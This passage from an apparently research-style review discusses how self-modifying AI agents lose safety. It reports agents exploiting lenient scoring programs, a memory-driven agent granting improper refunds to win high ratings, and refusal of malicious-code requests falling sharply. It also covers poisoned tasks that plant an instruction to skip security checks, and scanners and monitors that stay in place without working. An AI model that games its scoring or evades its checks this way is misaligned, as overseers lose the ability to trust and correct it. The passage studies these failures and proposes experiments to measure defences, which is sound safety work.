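| Workflow | AFlow | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Workflow | AFlow | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% |

Absolute-Zero is a method in which a model invents coding problems, solves them and trains on the results. Shao and colleagues tested four models trained this way on three general safety benchmarks, and safety fell in all twelve comparisons. Most of these drops were much smaller than the ones in the table. On HarmBench, for example, the share of the smaller general model's answers that were safe fell from 64.0% to 59.5%. When they repeated the training and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually. The models had generated no explicitly harmful training material, so screening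 their training material for harmful content would not have prevented the decline.

SEAgent operates a computer through its screen and practises on increasingly difficult tasks based on its earlier failures. Shao and colleagues obtained the figures of 39.5% and 55.3% by testing SEAgent's published weights and the model it started from on 140 of the 492 tasks in RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for such agents. A rule-based program scored the results. Unsafe completions rose from 18.2% to 71.4% for phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% for tasks involving reCAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out of websites.

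The before and after figures do not cover exactly the same cases. For phishing emails, the rates were 55.6% and 72.7%, which correspond to 5 in 9 and 8 in 11, and no single number of cases below 99 gives both. The overall rise of about 16 percentage points is large enough to take seriously, but it is less precise than the decimals suggest.

### Changes to memory

SE-Agent, a coding agent unrelated to SEAgent, learned from 50 software problems over three rounds and saved the strategies it found. Its refusal rate for requests to write malicious code then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Its weights did not change, so the saved text alone caused the drop. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised the rate to only 66.9%.

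Memory can also change behaviour abruptly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its rate of unsafe answers was stable until round 60 and then rose sharply, so the owner would have found nothing unusual at round 50. Shortly before the rise, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned that refunds bring high ratings. Each test had only ten questions, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

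*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found a similar effect in web and simulated household tasks. Experience from harmless tasks made attacks more successful for every model and setting tested.

Both effects can occur even as performance improves. *SEABench* (September 2026) compared modified agents with unmodified ones in nine combinations of model and changeable component. Across 720 tests, task completion rose from 35.7% to 47.2%, but the modified agents also had significantly more safety failures. Completion improved in eight of the nine combinations, so a modification gate that checked only task completion would have accepted those eight. The benchmark deliberately puts agents under pressure, so it does not show how often such failures happen in normal use.

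### Changes to tools and workflow

The tool experiment gave agents two similar tasks in each of 25 cases. An agent could write a tool for the first task and reuse it in the second, where security mattered more. About half of the unsafe results came from flaws in the tools, and the rest from careless use of sound tools. The 76% figure in Shao and colleagues' introduction is the result for the worst of the eight models. They did not test agents on the second task without a saved tool, so the experiment shows that such agents often produce insecure software, but not that saving and reusing tools made them worse.

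In a separate test, Shao and colleagues had agents turn outside software projects containing hidden malicious code into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.3% of the projects. When told to assess each project's safety first, the same model refused 69.0%. A simple check before adding a tool can therefore help a lot, although the model still accepted nearly a third of the malicious projects.

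The workflow experiment is the most relevant to redundancy. AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to organise calls to a model, started with a single step that generated an answer. After 20 rounds of optimisation on coding problems, the best workflow generated three answers independently, then combined them into one. Shao and colleagues found that the combining step tended to favour more detailed answers, including harmful ones.

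A simple calculation supports their explanation. The original workflow refused 36.3% of the malicious requests. If the new one refused only when all three attempts did, and the attempts were independent, it would refuse

$$0.363^3 \approx 4.8\%.$$

The measured refusal rate was 5.6%, whereas a majority vote among independent attempts would have refused about 30%. The last step seems to have let actions through as if a single "safe" vote were enough. In the coding-agent voting study, by contrast, majority voting removed isolated failures.

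The Darwin Gödel Machine developed a workflow that makes several attempts and uses another model to choose the best. Optimisers may therefore add redundancy when it raises their scores. But redundancy that helps an agent complete a task can make refusal less likely, because one attempt that complies is enough. Instructing the model in AFlow's last step to pay attention to safety reduced the attack success rate only from 83.1% to 77.5%.

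### Checks that stayed in place

Some safety checks remain in place but do not cover the route through which an agent modifies itself. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Lin, Deng and colleagues tested Hermes, an open-source agent framework with a built-in security scanner. The scanner blocked one of 40 attacks on Hermes's self-modification route. They also report that all 40 attacks persisted, which is hard to reconcile with the scanner result unless the blocked attack succeeded in another way. Either way, the scanner gave almost no protection on this route. The study does not show that self-modification broke the scanner, which may never have covered the route properly.

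Despite the Infinity Machine's protected kernel, its agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within one iteration. In two of these cases the agents disclosed the problem in their notes or messages, so reading those would have been an easy way to find it. *Infinity Machine* reports no observed attempt to read hidden test data or escape a sandbox. But its developer did not systematically audit the agents' records for such attempts, and describes the result as an absence of observed incidents, not a measured rate.

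An audit would also have shown little about the effects of self-modification. The gate fully evaluated only one change that the system had proposed making to itself, and rejected it. The change raised the score on one set of tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 but doubled the cost. All the research results therefore came from the original version of the agent.

The system's autonomous mode is a better example of redundancy failing. One agent writes a scoring program for a research problem, and the kernel tests the program on known cases. A second agent then tries to exploit the program, and a third later checks the best solution without access to it. In one of three runs, the first agent wrote the scoring range backwards, so that better solutions would receive lower scores. None of the checks caught this. The kernel compared individual values but not their direction, and the second agent read the range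 as the first had intended. The third agent checked only the solution, which was valid.

The mistake did no harm because the search found no improvement. The developer had made the same mistake by hand in an earlier project. The three checks were of different kinds, but none covered this mistake.

### Which safety measure each finding concerns

Shao and colleagues mostly measured a weakening of trained-in safe behaviour, which is not a failure of either redundancy or input/output limits. But if this weakening leads the company's agent to propose five times as many unsafe actions, and the three checkers still miss the same fraction, five times as many will get through. An intact list of permitted actions still blocks any action not on it.

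The weakening becomes a problem for redundancy if the checkers run on the agent's own model and the agent trains that model further, because the agent and its checkers may all become more permissive at once. This is only an inference, because Shao and colleagues tested whether models refused harmful requests, not whether they recognised another agent's harmful actions.

STOP measured the removal of a sandbox, so its result concerns input/output limits. It does not estimate how often an agent would remove one of several redundant checkers.

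The third finding is that a check can remain in place without working. The false-report detector was a single monitor, so that trial provides little evidence about redundancy. The Hermes scanner was meant to restrict what entered the agent's lasting state, so its failure concerns input limits. The reversed score concerns redundancy, though self-modification did not cause it. The monitor-validity failures and the SEAR verifier, discussed earlier, also involved checks that ran without working.

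### What successors inherit

Researchers have better evidence about stopping harm as it enters or leaves an agent than about repairing the agent's successors. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that a single success shows that an attack works, while showing that a repair works requires considering every later situation in which the harmful material could become active again. Blocking an action also does not show that its cause is gone, since a harmful skill may remain available for the next job.

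Pu and colleagues describe an experiment that followed a fault through later versions of Hyperagents, a system that can modify both an agent and its own procedure for making modifications. Roesner and Kohno (2026) contaminated some of the benchmark tasks, and the system saved an instruction to skip a standard security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks. They still did so after further modification on a clean benchmark, so removing the contaminated tasks did not repair them.

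Shao and colleagues' repairs were also incomplete. Additional safety training raised one Absolute-Zero model's safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%. This was measured directly after the repair, so it does not show whether the gain would survive another round of self-training.

Gong and colleagues warn that when several successors fail in similar ways, they may have inherited a fault, or they may all fail because they use the same underlying model. To tell which, researchers have to trace the changes and test the versions separately. Gong and colleagues add that well-known experiments on sandbox escapes and hidden behaviours do not necessarily show that risk accumulates over repeated self-improvement.

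### The missing comparison

None of these experiments tested redundant checks and input/output limits by running the same self-modifying system with and without each over many modifications. STOP varied a warning, and the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment varied the parts that improve performance. Shao and colleagues compared agents before and after modification, but without the two safety measures.

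Researchers have proposed similar comparisons for other purposes. Pu and colleagues recommend paired continuations, in which two copies of a system run from the same point with equal budgets, one using the old improvement procedure and one using the new. Jiang (2026), in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, calls for comparisons with systems that use as much computation but don't modify themselves, since extra computation alone might explain a gain.

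The same method would work for safety measures. Researchers could make many copies of one agent and divide them into four groups: one with neither measure, one with three checkers, one with an output filter, and one with both. All the copies would get the same tasks and budget. After every ten modifications, say, they would test each successor with programs that no agent could edit. They would also need copies that cannot modify themselves, to show how well the checks work on an agent that stays the same.

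Let $u_0(n)$ be the share of a successor's actions that cause harm after $n$ modifications when its checks are switched off, and $u_c(n)$ the share when they are on. The remaining risk is then

$$R(n) = \frac{u_c(n)}{u_0(n)}.$$

If $u_0$ rises from 1% to 4% and $u_c$ from 0.01% to 0.04%, $R$ stays at 0.01. The agent has become less safe, but the checks work as well as before. If $u_0$ instead stays at 1% while $u_c$ rises from 0.01% to 1%, $R$ rises to 1 and the checks no longer help. Researchers should measure both shares on the same successor, because agents that develop under different checks may also differ in other ways. Measurements with the checks off should use a simulated copy.

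Researchers would also have to run the experiment with the checks inside the agent's write access, to measure how often agents remove or weaken them, and with the checks outside it, to measure how often they stop working anyway.

Such an experiment needs many runs, because successors of the same agent may develop very differently. Researchers need about 62 runs per group, or about 250 for the four groups, to distinguish a measure that fails in 10% of runs from one that fails in 30%, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. A single Darwin Gödel Machine run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, so 250 runs in sequence would take almost ten years.

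Cheaper tasks would make the experiment feasible. The Infinity Machine spent $8.22 testing its one proposed change. At that price, testing 100 changes in each of 250 runs would cost about $200,000, which a large laboratory could afford. Adding the version with the checks in the other position would double the cost. So would adding a second base model, which is needed to show that the result is not specific to the first.
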